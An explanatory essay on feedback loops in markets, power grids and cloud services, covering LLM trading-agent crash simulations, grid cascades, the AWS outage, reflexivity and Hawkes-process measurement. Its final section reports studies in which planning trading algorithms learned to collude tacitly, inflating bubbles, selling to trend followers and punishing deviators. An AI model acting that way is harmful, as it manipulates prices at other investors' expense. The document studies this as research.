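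Language models can also sell a whole position at once. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena gave three models a position of 300 shares and asked them for trading decisions under various market conditions. Given a false report of bad news about the company, two models sold every time and the third sold 77 percent of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold all or almost all of the shares.

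The models differed when there was no headline and only the price changed. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash usually sold after a large fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if its position was already losing money.

Wang and Saxena then put agents that followed these decisions into a simulated market with bargain hunters. They also used this market to model the Flash Crash. They counted any fall of at least 5 percent as a crash. With 400 agents, the false headline caused a crash in every run, whichever model the agents were based on, and the average fall was nearly 10 percent. In a separate test without false news, 400 agents based on DeepSeek deepened the simulated Flash Crash from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. Agents based on Luna did not deepen it, because they did not sell when prices fell.

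The main result depends mostly on how quickly the agents sell. Together, the 400 agents hold 120,000 shares. When one program sold that many over ten minutes, the price fell by only 2.6 percent. But each agent makes a decision every 240 seconds and sells its entire position in one order, so nearly all the shares reach the market within four minutes, faster than the bargain hunters can buy them near the old price.

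Spreading the sales out makes a crash less likely. When the agents' decision cycles varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13 percent of runs, though 600 caused one in 97 percent. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused crashes, but 400 still did every time. Real trading systems often split orders, so assuming that each agent sells its whole position in one order probably exaggerates the danger from small groups of agents.

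The simulated market is also thin, like the market for a lightly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to produce a crash in every run. That is around 1 percent of the AI-run trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those accounts would all have to hold the same stock and react in the same way.

A shared exit rule did even more damage than the models' decisions. When every agent automatically sold after a 3 percent loss, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price falling by more than half. The first sales pushed more agents past the 3 percent limit, and their sales pushed others past it. Like portfolio insurance, the rule was meant to limit each investor's loss, but investors were selling into a market where everyone else was following the same rule.

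### Telling a crowded exit from a justified fall

A price may fall because an asset is worth less or because too many of its holders are trying to sell. The clearest sign of a crowded exit is that the price recovers once the selling stops. Khandani and Lo took the rebound on 10 August 2007 as strong evidence of forced selling, since a real decline in the value of the funds' strategies should have lasted. The rebound in 1987 was less clear. According to the task force, the Dow gained almost 200 points in the first hour of Tuesday's trading but had lost them all by noon. By Wednesday's close it had regained more than half of Monday's loss. Forced selling may therefore explain part of the fall, though the Federal Reserve's promise on Tuesday morning to supply liquidity probably also helped prices recover.

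The pattern of losses can also help show whether forced selling caused a fall. In August 2007 the simulated strategy lost money for two days while the S&P 500 rose, which suggests that the problem lay in the funds' holdings rather than the market as a whole. In October 2025 a cryptocurrency called ATOM briefly fell from $4 to $0.001 on Binance, according to CoinShares. A tariff on Chinese goods could hardly explain such a brief and extreme fall. But FTI Consulting notes that the wider crypto market kept falling into December, so forced selling cannot explain the whole decline.

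Bad news and forced selling often occur together. If bad news justifies a 5 percent fall and forced selling has a multiplier of 1.67, the price falls by 8.3 percent and should later recover 3.3 percentage points. Wang and Saxena found a similar overshoot when they lowered the simulated stock's true value by 8 percent. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price 10 to 11 percent below the new value.

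The speed of the decline also matters. Kohli replayed past crashes with AI agents managing 10 percent of the market. The agents deepened the rapid 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points but made the low point of the slower 2008 decline 1.5 points shallower. In the 2008 replay, they sold early and had begun to buy again before the market reached its lowest point.

These tests work best in hindsight. During a crash, a buyer cannot be sure whether the sellers need cash or know something bad about the asset, so the buyer demands a lower price or waits, which deepens the fall. Even a buyer who correctly identifies a crowded exit can run out of money before prices recover. In August 2007, only funds whose lenders let them keep their positions through Thursday fully benefited from Friday's rebound.

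## Can protective systems make an emergency worse?

A rule that sells shares after a 3 percent loss protects one investor but lowers the price for everyone who still holds them. Power grids and computer networks contain many similar rules. A generator disconnects when high voltage could damage it, a data centre switches to its own batteries when the supply flickers, and a program that gets no answer sends its request again. Each response is reasonable for the system that makes it but leaves the other systems with less supply, less demand or more traffic.

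Suppose ten servers share 800 requests per second equally, and each shuts down if it receives more than 88. If one fails, the other nine receive 88.9 each, so they all shut down. With a limit of 90, all nine would keep running. The two systems behave identically in normal operation, because a protective rule does nothing until something crosses its limit. The loop gain is zero below the limit but can jump well above 1 beyond it, and identical limits make every device respond at once.

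### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

Continental Europe's grid runs at 50 hertz, or 50 cycles per second, when generation matches demand. Surplus generation raises the frequency and a shortage lowers it. The frequency is almost the same from Portugal to Turkey, so it is a shared signal for every device on the grid.

Until 2011, Germany required solar systems on low-voltage networks to switch off when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, explains why such rules exist. If a fault cuts a neighbourhood off from the main grid, local generators can keep its wires live and endanger people. An abnormal frequency is one sign that a neighbourhood has been cut off.

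The rule was harmless while solar power was scarce. By 2011, according to the German economy ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services*, about 9 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, as much as 9 to 13 large power stations, could shut down at once on a sunny day. Europe's reserve could cover a sudden loss of only 3 GW. NS Energy reports that the frequency in Germany reached the rule's threshold of 50.2 hertz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again during a European disturbance in 2006.

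In 2014, while Germany and Italy were still adjusting their older systems, ENTSO-E simulated the risk that would remain afterwards. In one run, the grid starts at 50.1 hertz on a day of low demand and suddenly loses 2 GW of demand. The frequency passes 50.2 hertz, and 6.3 GW of small generators switch off. The surplus becomes a shortage, and the frequency falls to 49.5 hertz, which is low enough that more than 5 GW of other generators switch off. The fall stops only when automatic load shedding cuts off some customers.

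The disconnections at 50.2 hertz were negative feedback that corrected far too much. The disconnections at 49.5 hertz were positive feedback, because they removed generation from a grid that was already short of it. ENTSO-E concluded that generators with a combined output of more than 4.5 GW should never switch off together at 50.2 hertz.

Germany's retrofit was cheap compared with a continental blackout, but slow. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by network operators and the solar industry, estimated that technicians would have to adjust about 315,000 systems over three years, at a cost of €65 million to €175 million. Most systems needed a visit. The Bundesregierung's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), the federal ordinance requiring the work, called for settings that reduce output gradually as the frequency rises, where the equipment allowed it. Otherwise, technicians had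 to assign each system one of 16 switch-off frequencies between 50.25 and 51.00 hertz, so that the capacity was spread evenly across them.

A simple calculation shows why spreading the thresholds helps. Suppose the grid has a surplus of 2 GW when the frequency reaches 50.2 hertz, and 9 GW of solar power switches off. The surplus becomes a shortage of 7 GW, more than twice the reserve. Now divide the 9 GW equally among the 16 frequencies, which puts 0.56 GW at each. By the time four groups have switched off, the surplus has become a shortage of 0.25 GW. The frequency stops rising, and the other 12 groups stay connected. In general, if a total capacity C switches off in n equal groups, the resulting shortage can be no larger than

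C/n

provided that each group responds before the frequency reaches the next setting. With C at 9 GW, even three groups would keep the shortage within the reserve.

This works because switching off generation lowers the frequency, which moves the remaining systems further from their limits. It would not have kept the ten servers running. Even if their limits had ranged from 81 to 99 requests, one failure would have pushed the load past the lowest limits, and those shutdowns would have pushed it past the rest.

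By August 2014 technicians had adjusted 200,000 systems, somewhat behind schedule (pv magazine, 2014). The ordinance exempted systems of 10 kilowatts or less and those that would have needed new equipment. The government also extended the programme to about 21,000 wind, biomass and other plants, after a study found that 27 GW of German capacity would disconnect at 49.5 hertz. pv Europe reports that the solar retrofit is complete. Gradual reduction has been mandatory for new solar equipment across Europe since 2018, and according to Clean Energy Wire it has already helped to stabilise the frequency.

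### Data centres that leave the grid together

Large customers can also disturb a grid by disconnecting from it. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, reconstructs the next 82 seconds.

Many faults on power lines are brief, so automatic equipment at each end of the line tried three times to reconnect it. This fault was permanent, and the attempts caused five more voltage dips after the first. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the line's protection cleared every one correctly.

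Some of the data centres nearby had controls that count voltage dips. A typical setting moves the site to backup power after three dips within a minute and keeps it there until somebody reconnects it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. In total, about 1,500 MW left, all of it from data centres.

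Two protective schemes had combined badly, since one kept testing the line and the other treated each failed test as a sign of an unreliable supply. The data centres had similar settings, so they disconnected together, too quickly for anyone to intervene. But there was hardly any feedback, because their disconnection did not cause further dips. The frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage back to its normal range. NERC is mainly concerned about growth, because planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not of so much demand.

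The amount of demand that disconnects at once has grown since then. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW moved to backup power after a single line fault in the same area. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, describes it as the largest such transfer for PJM, the regional grid operator, and attributes it to how the data centres probably respond to voltage dips. PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Their owners may disagree, because they bear the cost if a dip damages equipment or interrupts their computers.

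### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, automatic disconnections set off a runaway loop, and more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. The protective systems were all responding to voltage, which depends on reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that does no useful work. Generators in southern Spain were absorbing reactive power, which lowers the voltage. When high voltage caused one to disconnect, the voltage rose further and brought others closer to their limits.

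ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) identifies three large disconnections. At 12:32:57 p.m. a transformer near Granada tripped, which disconnected 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later, 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and a further 928 MW followed across several provinces within about two seconds. The Spanish and Portuguese grids then lost synchronisation with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:24 they had lost their last link to France.

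The loop needed an initial rise in voltage to start. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* recounts how grid operators had calmed two episodes of oscillation in the preceding half hour by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Under Spanish rules, they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so they absorbed less just when the grid needed them to absorb more.

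Several conventional power stations also controlled voltage less well than the rules required. Operators could have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, but these had to be switched on by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of this capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. Some of the reactors were off because operators had disconnected them minutes earlier, when the oscillations lowered the voltage.

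Some generators disconnected too soon. The panel found many protection settings that differed from the requirements, including voltage limits that were too low and trips without the usual delay. But even plants that followed the rules had little margin, because Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts (the standard European maximum is 420) and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age.

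Automatic disconnection turned high voltage into a collapse, but poor voltage control had let the voltage rise that far. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, also blamed voltage control rather than renewable energy, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). The panel did not find that any single weakness would have caused the blackout on its own.

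Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It responds to low frequency, which usually means the grid has too little generation. Here the generators were disconnecting because of high voltage, and cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage because it reduces the flow on power lines.

The disconnection from France was also automatic, but it probably did a great deal of good. A small area of southern France briefly lost power, but the rest of Europe's grid had no significant disturbance.

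### Overload that outlasts its trigger

The loop in a power grid ends once the grid has gone dark, because there is nothing left to disconnect, but an overloaded computer service can keep running in a bad state for hours after the original problem has gone. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) called this a metastable failure and observed that features meant to improve efficiency or reliability are often the root cause. Brooker (2021) recommends the paper in a blog post but points out that specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew the pattern.

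A common version starts with retries. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that can answer 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A client resends its request after waiting four steps for an answer.

The tipping point is a backlog of roughly 140 requests, because the server answers 35 per step and a new request would then wait four steps, the limit that triggers a retry. If demand jumps to 70 requests per step for three steps, the backlog grows to 105, nobody waits long enough to retry, and the server clears the backlog in 21 steps once demand returns to its normal 30. If the jump lasts five steps, the backlog reaches at least 175. Even after demand has returned to 30, each request produces at least one retry, so the server receives about 60 requests per step and can answer only 35. The backlog keeps growing,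 and the server spends part of its time answering duplicates of requests it has already served.

The loop gain in this system is below 1 for a small disturbance and above 1 for a large one, so the service would appear safe in a test with a three-step surge. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that the failure disappears if clients wait longer before each new retry. They prefer to have the server answer original requests before retries, because this avoids the extra waiting.

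*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes three states a system can be in. A stable system recovers from any temporary overload. A vulnerable one runs normally until a large enough trigger pushes it into the metastable state, where it stays. Companies often choose to run in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. For example, a service whose database can answer 300 requests per second can handle 3,000 if a cache of recent answers responds to 90 percent of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

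Huang and colleagues studied 22 probable cases from 11 organisations, and had to use their judgement because incident reports often lacked detail. Retries kept the overload going in more than half of the cases. In a similar proportion, engineers restored the service by reducing its load directly, for instance by dropping requests. The outages most often lasted between four and ten hours.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

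Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an outage in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. It lasted about 14 and a half hours, although engineers repaired the original fault in less than three. The times below come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

| Pacific time | Problem | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. | Empty address record for a database service | Software fault |
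| 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | Server manager could not renew its leases | Self-sustaining overload |
| 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | Delayed network settings for new servers | Backlog |
| 5:30 to 9:36 a.m. | Load balancers removed healthy capacity | Automatic failover |

The software fault was in the system that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. For reliability, three independent programs update these addresses, each by applying a plan. One program, which was running unusually slowly, checked at the start that its plan was newer than the previous one. Another program then installed a much newer plan, which the slow program overwrote with its old one. The other program then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left DynamoDB without any addresses. The automation could not restore them, so engineers had to do it by hand.

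This was an ordinary timing error that could occur only because several programs were updating the same record. It did not require an overload.

The overload began when DynamoDB returned. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, has a manager that holds a temporary lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes. Renewal requires DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. At 2:25 a.m. the manager began to re-establish them across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before it could finish them, and each failed attempt went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it closely matches Huang and colleagues' description of a metastable failure, because the overload continued after its trigger had gone.

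Engineers had no established procedure for recovering from this state. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's computers, which cleared the queues. The manager had all its leases back by 5:28.

That recovery created a large backlog of network settings, and many new servers started before their settings arrived. Load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, regularly check that each server is healthy. New servers that were working but not yet reachable failed these checks, then passed, then failed again. The changing results overloaded the checking system and delayed its checks, which set off automatic failovers that took whole groups of servers out of service and left some applications with too little capacity for their traffic.

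At 9:36 a.m. AWS engineers switched off automatic failover. All the healthy capacity came back and the connection errors stopped, which is fairly direct evidence that the protective system was causing this part of the outage. Engineers turned failover back on that afternoon. AWS planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, and to slow incoming work when queues grow long.

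The overload and the failovers account for only part of the remaining 12 hours. Recovery also took time because backlogs had to be cleared and engineers kept limiting new requests until they were confident that the system was stable. Servers already running when the outage began stayed healthy throughout.

### How often does protection work?

These cases are a poor guide to how protective systems usually perform, because nobody publishes a report when a circuit breaker isolates a fault and nothing else happens. In Virginia, the line's protection cleared six faults in 82 seconds without trouble, and the event became known only because of how the data centres responded. Even among published incidents, metastable failures are a minority. Huang (2022) found 21 in a search of more than 600 incident reports. They are more common among severe outages, and accounted for at least 4 of 15 major AWS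 outages over a decade.

Removing the protection would not necessarily have produced a better outcome. A generator that stays connected when voltage is dangerously high may be damaged, and then it can't help restore the grid. A program that never retries will fail if even one message is lost. The solar rule protected people from live wires, and the German retrofit changed the settings without removing the protection.

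To compare the benefits of protective devices with the damage they cause, engineers would need to know how often the devices act and how often the result is harmless. The Iberian panel recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected generator disconnection during normal operation, to find faulty settings before they contribute to a blackout. Records of these investigations would also show how many disconnections did no harm.

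## What is reflexivity, and can it be measured?

Trading programs and banks that use risk models trade on forecasts, and their trades can change the outcomes being forecast. This two-way influence between forecasts and outcomes is an example of reflexivity. The generators that disconnected in Spain, by contrast, responded to the voltage itself and not to a forecast of it.

### Soros's argument

The investor George Soros began developing the idea of reflexivity as a student of the philosopher Karl Popper in London. *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (Soros, 2014) starts from the premise that people never perfectly understand a situation in which they take part. Their thinking has a cognitive function, which is to understand the world, and a manipulative function, which is to change it to their advantage. When both operate at once, the facts that should test a belief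 partly depend on that belief. For example, saying "I love you" may change the listener's feelings, and the listener's response may change the speaker's. A belief about whether it is raining is not reflexive, because it has no effect on the weather.

Soros argues that market prices can alter the economic conditions they are supposed to reflect. When easy credit raises house prices, fewer borrowers default, so lenders relax their standards, which raises prices again. The lenders mistakenly think that the value of a house doesn't depend on how freely they lend. In the 1970s, banks similarly judged countries such as Brazil by their debts relative to their economies or exports. New loans improved those ratios and so attracted more loans, until American interest rates rose and the bubble burst in 1982.

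Soros distinguishes negative feedback, which brings beliefs and reality closer together, from positive feedback, which drives them apart. He sees equilibrium as an extreme case of negative feedback, while economists usually treat it as the normal state of a market.

Soros limits reflexivity to situations with "thinking participants" and leaves open whether a computerised trading program counts as one. A feedback loop can have the same form without any thinking, as the one between the two Amazon pricing programs did. In a postscript to the essay, he softens the division between social and natural systems, partly in response to Beinhocker (2013), and accepts that human and non-human complex systems have much in common.

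### Prophecies and pricing models

The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whom Soros names as a forerunner, described a simpler case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail. They withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton's term covers beliefs that start out false and become true because people act on them. Reflexivity is broader, because the belief can keep changing as it affects events, and it may never come true.

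*An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, traces the history of the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. The Merton in the name is Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist Robert K. Merton. When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices often differed considerably from the formula's. Traders began to carry sheets of calculated prices and to trade on the differences, and market prices moved closer to the formula's.

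The fit worsened after the crash of October 1987, as options that protect against a large fall became persistently more expensive than the standard formula implied. Portfolio insurance, the selling rule that many institutions followed during the crash, came from the same theory of options. MacKenzie therefore suggests that using the theory may have helped cause a crash that made it less accurate, which he calls counterperformativity. The earlier improvement in fit may also have come from cheaper trading and easier borrowing, which brought real markets closer to the formula's assumptions whether or not traders believed in it.

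### Is the idea too vague to test?

Soros's theory is hard to test because almost any price chart seems to fit it. A boom may run its full course, or negative feedback may end it at any time. Soros says busts are usually more abrupt than booms, except in currency markets, where rises and falls are symmetrical. An article from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, calls reflexivity "difficult, if not impossible, to model".

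Soros concedes part of the objection, writing that by Popper's standards both his interpretation of markets and the orthodox one are "pseudo-scientific". He offers his investment record as evidence for his theory, while noting that his approach worked in public markets and failed in private equity. One investor's profits are weak evidence for a general theory, since they could come from judgement or luck that has little to do with it. Soros also says that much depends on whether anyone can model reflexive feedback properly. Researchers have since made progress on narrower versions of the problem.

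### Endogenous risk

The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin described one version of reflexivity in *Endogenous Risk* (2003). Endogenous risk is the part of market risk that participants create by responding to prices and to each other. Standard risk models treat market risk as if it came entirely from outside, as in roulette, where a gambler's bet does not affect where the ball lands.

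Suppose a bank limits its shareholding so that it expects to lose more than $2.33 million on only one day in a hundred. If price changes follow a normal distribution, that loss is 2.33 standard deviations. The bank can therefore hold $100 million of shares when their daily standard deviation is 1 percent. If its model correctly forecasts a rise to 1.5 percent, the bank must cut its holding to about $67 million. A single bank can sell that many shares without affecting the market, so the forecast remains correct.

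Now suppose every bank uses the same model and sells a third of its shares. If their sales raise the standard deviation to 2 percent, the loss each bank should expect to exceed one day in a hundred is $3.1 million instead of $2.33 million. Every bank is now over the limit despite selling to meet it, because the model was accurate only as long as few banks acted on it. Meeting the limit would require another round of sales, as with funds forced to sell after a loss.

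Danielsson and Shin compare this with the Millennium Bridge, a London footbridge that swayed when crowds walked across it on its opening day in June 2000 and closed two days later. People push slightly sideways with each step, but in a crowd walking at random those pushes mostly cancel. The probability of a thousand people falling into step by chance seems practically zero, but these pedestrians were all on the same moving bridge. When it swayed, they adjusted their balance together, which made it sway more.

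Igor Belykh and colleagues later showed in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (2021) that people can make a bridge sway without walking in step. As each person tries to stay upright, the sideways forces from their feet can on average add energy to the sway, even if everyone keeps their own rhythm. For markets, this suggests that many banks with different models could still amplify a disturbance if each tends to push prices further in the direction they are already moving.

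### Performative prediction

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues gave the problem a general mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data it is later tested on. A developer might retrain the model on the new data, but the new model changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues ask when this process reaches a stable point, where retraining no longer changes the model.

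Their condition uses three quantities:

- ε (sensitivity) is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The size of a shift is the average distance by which data points would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- γ (strong convexity) is the minimum curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best parameters.
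- β (smoothness) limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.

Suppose two versions of the model differ by a distance d. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slope of the loss differs by at most βεd. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, the best parameters for the two sets of data can differ by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the difference by no more than εβ/γ, and the process must converge if

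ε < γ/β

The quantity εβ/γ is an upper bound on the loop gain. If it is 1 or more, some models never settle, but others may still settle because their actual gain is below the bound.

In the simplest example, a program forecasts how many dollars a share will rise after a good earnings report. Without any forecast, the average rise would be μ. Traders act on the forecast θ, and each dollar of predicted rise adds ε dollars to the actual one. Retraining then gives

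θ' = μ + εθ

If the loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so the forecast converges only if |ε| < 1. The condition uses the absolute value because ε is negative when traders bet against the forecast and so reduce the rise. If the forecast converges, it settles at μ/(1 − ε). The table sets μ at $10 and starts with a forecast of $10.

| Times retrained | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.2 | ε = −0.5 | ε = −1.2 |
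|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 19.0 | 22.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 36.4 | 7.5 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 34.4 | 53.7 | 6.3 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 41.0 | 74.4 | 6.9 | 15.9 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 46.9 | 99.3 | 6.6 | −9.0 |
| Settles at | 20 | 100 | never | 6.67 | never |

The case of ε = 0.9 is the most misleading. The forecast eventually reaches $100 and the share rises by $100, so the forecast would pass a test of accuracy, even though only $10 of the rise would have happened without it. We therefore cannot tell from a model's record of success how far it has produced its own results.

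The value of ε also depends on how many people use the model. If each percentage point of the market that follows the forecast adds 0.02 to ε, ε is negligible when only one small fund follows it and reaches 1 when half the market does.

A lower learning rate can cure overcorrection, but it only slows the growth of error in a self-reinforcing forecast. Suppose the developer moves the forecast halfway towards the newest result at each retraining. With ε = −1.2, the remaining error changes sign and shrinks to a tenth of its size at each step, so the forecast settles quickly. With ε = 1.2, the error still grows by 10 percent at each step.

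Researchers can measure the effect of predictions directly when they can change the predictions. Celestine Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did this for online search in *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024), whose title adapts MacKenzie's. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and the researchers recorded how the volunteers' clicks changed. Researchers can't randomly change prices across a whole stock market, so they have had to infer feedback in markets from the timing of events.

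### Counting the aftershocks

Their main tool is the Hawkes process, which seismologists adapted to model earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a market, the events are usually changes in a price. The expected rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here λ₀ is the rate of events with outside causes, such as responses to news. The sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ, and the function φ describes how much each one raises the current rate. The area under φ is the branching ratio n.

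An outside event directly triggers n events on average, those trigger n² more, and so on. Counting the original, the total is

1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n)

provided that n is below 1. As Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, point out, n is also the proportion of all events that earlier events triggered.

| Branching ratio n | Events per outside event | Share triggered by earlier events | Variance of counts divided by mean |
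|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 30% | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 70% | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90% | 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% | 10,000 |

The last column shows an effect of n that can be measured in the data. If events were independent, the number in each long period would have a variance equal to its mean. When events trigger each other, they come in bursts, and the variance is 1/(1 − n)² times the mean. At n = 1, which physicists call a critical point, the expected size of a burst is infinite, although each burst still dies out eventually. Above 1, a burst can grow forever.

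### Did automation make markets more reflexive?

Filimonov and Sornette applied the method to the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the 2010 Flash Crash. They examined about 24 million changes in the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer from January 1998 to August 2010. They used midpoints because the last trade price can bounce between buyers' and sellers' quotes without any real change in supply or demand.

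They estimated that outside information accounted for 70 percent of price changes in 1998 and less than 30 percent from 2007 on. The branching ratio had therefore risen from 0.3 to more than 0.7, and each outside event led to more than 3.3 price changes in total, up from 1.4. They attributed the increase to algorithmic and high-frequency trading and compared the branching ratio to a safety gauge on a nuclear reactor.

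Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract but found a branching ratio close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011, with no upward trend.

The two groups disagree about how long an event's influence lasts. Filimonov and Sornette assumed it fades exponentially and fitted the model to windows of 10 to 30 minutes. Short windows avoid mixing quiet and busy parts of the day, but they miss any influence that lasts for hours. Hardiman and colleagues let the influence fade much more slowly, by a power law, and fitted two months of trading at a time after adjusting for the usual daily pattern.

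To explain the discrepancy, Hardiman and colleagues generated artificial data in which n was always 1 but reactions became faster over the years, then analysed it with Filimonov and Sornette's method. The estimates were below 1 and rose steadily, much like the original results. In 1998 much of an event's influence arrived after the 30-minute window had ended, and as trading sped up, more of it arrived within the window.

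Hardiman and colleagues agree that short-term reflexivity has increased. On their account, automation has left the total amount of triggering unchanged but made it happen sooner. The shortest reaction time in their model fell exponentially, at a rate close to the growth in computer speed. Automation can still be harmful on this account, because overseers have less time to respond.

Their long windows create a different problem, because changes in the outside world can look like feedback. Suppose news causes an average of 50 price changes per hour in half the hours and 150 in the other half, at random, and no price change triggers another. The mean is 100 per hour. The variance is 2,600, of which 100 comes from ordinary chance and 2,500 from the changing rate of news. The variance is therefore 26 times the mean, which would imply a branching ratio of 0.8 even though this market has no feedback.

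Filimonov and Sornette argued in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2015) that outliers and shifts between market conditions can push estimates of the branching ratio towards 1. Spencer Wheatley, Alexander Wehrli and Sornette then allowed the rate of outside events to vary over time and rejected a branching ratio of 1 in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (2019). But a model that lets this rate vary too freely can make the opposite error and attribute real feedback to news. The timing of price changes alone cannot fully distinguish feedback from news, because either can cause a burst of trading.

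Filimonov and Sornette note that n includes order splitting as well as reactions between separate traders, so even a perfect estimate would not isolate those reactions. When a fund breaks one large sale into a thousand small ones, the later price changes follow the earlier ones, but all of them result from a single decision. The branching ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 for cryptocurrency liquidations on Hyperliquid is not comparable with n, because it counts only forced sales that other forced sales triggered through the price.

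### Price jumps without news

Another way to separate outside causes from feedback is to check whether news preceded large price jumps. In *Stock price jumps* (2008), Armand Joulin and colleagues found that most large jumps in individual shares had no identifiable news behind them. Later work compares volatility before and after each jump. After unexpected news, volatility rises suddenly and then fades. When the market generates the jump itself, volatility tends to build up beforehand and fade afterwards at a similar pace.

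In *Riding Wavelets* (2024), Cecilia Aubrun and colleagues developed an automatic way to sort jumps by these patterns without news data. Besides the build-up of volatility, they found that jumps differ in whether the price reverses afterwards and whether the jump continues an earlier trend. They also examined occasions when several shares jumped within the same minute, and argue that contagion between shares, rather than common news, caused a significant fraction of these joint jumps.

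The sorting assumes that news comes as a surprise. If traders expect an announcement or some of them learn of it early, volatility may build up before the jump even though the cause is external. The method is more convincing for thousands of jumps taken together than for any particular one.

### AI traders that plan around trend followers

In most of these examples, people or programs amplify a price movement without trying to. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji study traders that profit from causing the amplification. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing but can correct only a limited amount of it. A few informed speculators know more about the asset's value, and AI algorithms take the speculators' place in the simulations.

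The speculators would earn the most by buying together to create a bubble and then selling to the trend followers. They can do the same in reverse with a "negative bubble", in which the price falls too far. Two obstacles make such a plan hard to sustain:

- Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others, so a plan that was attractive at the start falls apart near the end.
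- If one speculator breaks ranks early and no large bubble forms, the others have little way to punish it.

The algorithms overcame both obstacles without communicating. They used Q-learning, which updates the expected payoff of each action in each situation. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) explains that an ordinary version only reacts to past outcomes. In the group's earlier experiments, these ordinary algorithms learned to trade less aggressively against one another, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. The newer version also plans by anticipating how a trade now will affect the situations it faces later. When the asset's value rose, the planning algorithms pushed the price above the new value, then gradually sold until the price returned to it.

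They sustained this with rules that respond to prices. In the earlier experiments, at least when the market had little random trading, an unusual price movement set off a spell of aggressive trading that punished whoever had broken the pattern. The planning algorithms learned a more elaborate version, in which they created and exploited bubbles when trend following was strong.

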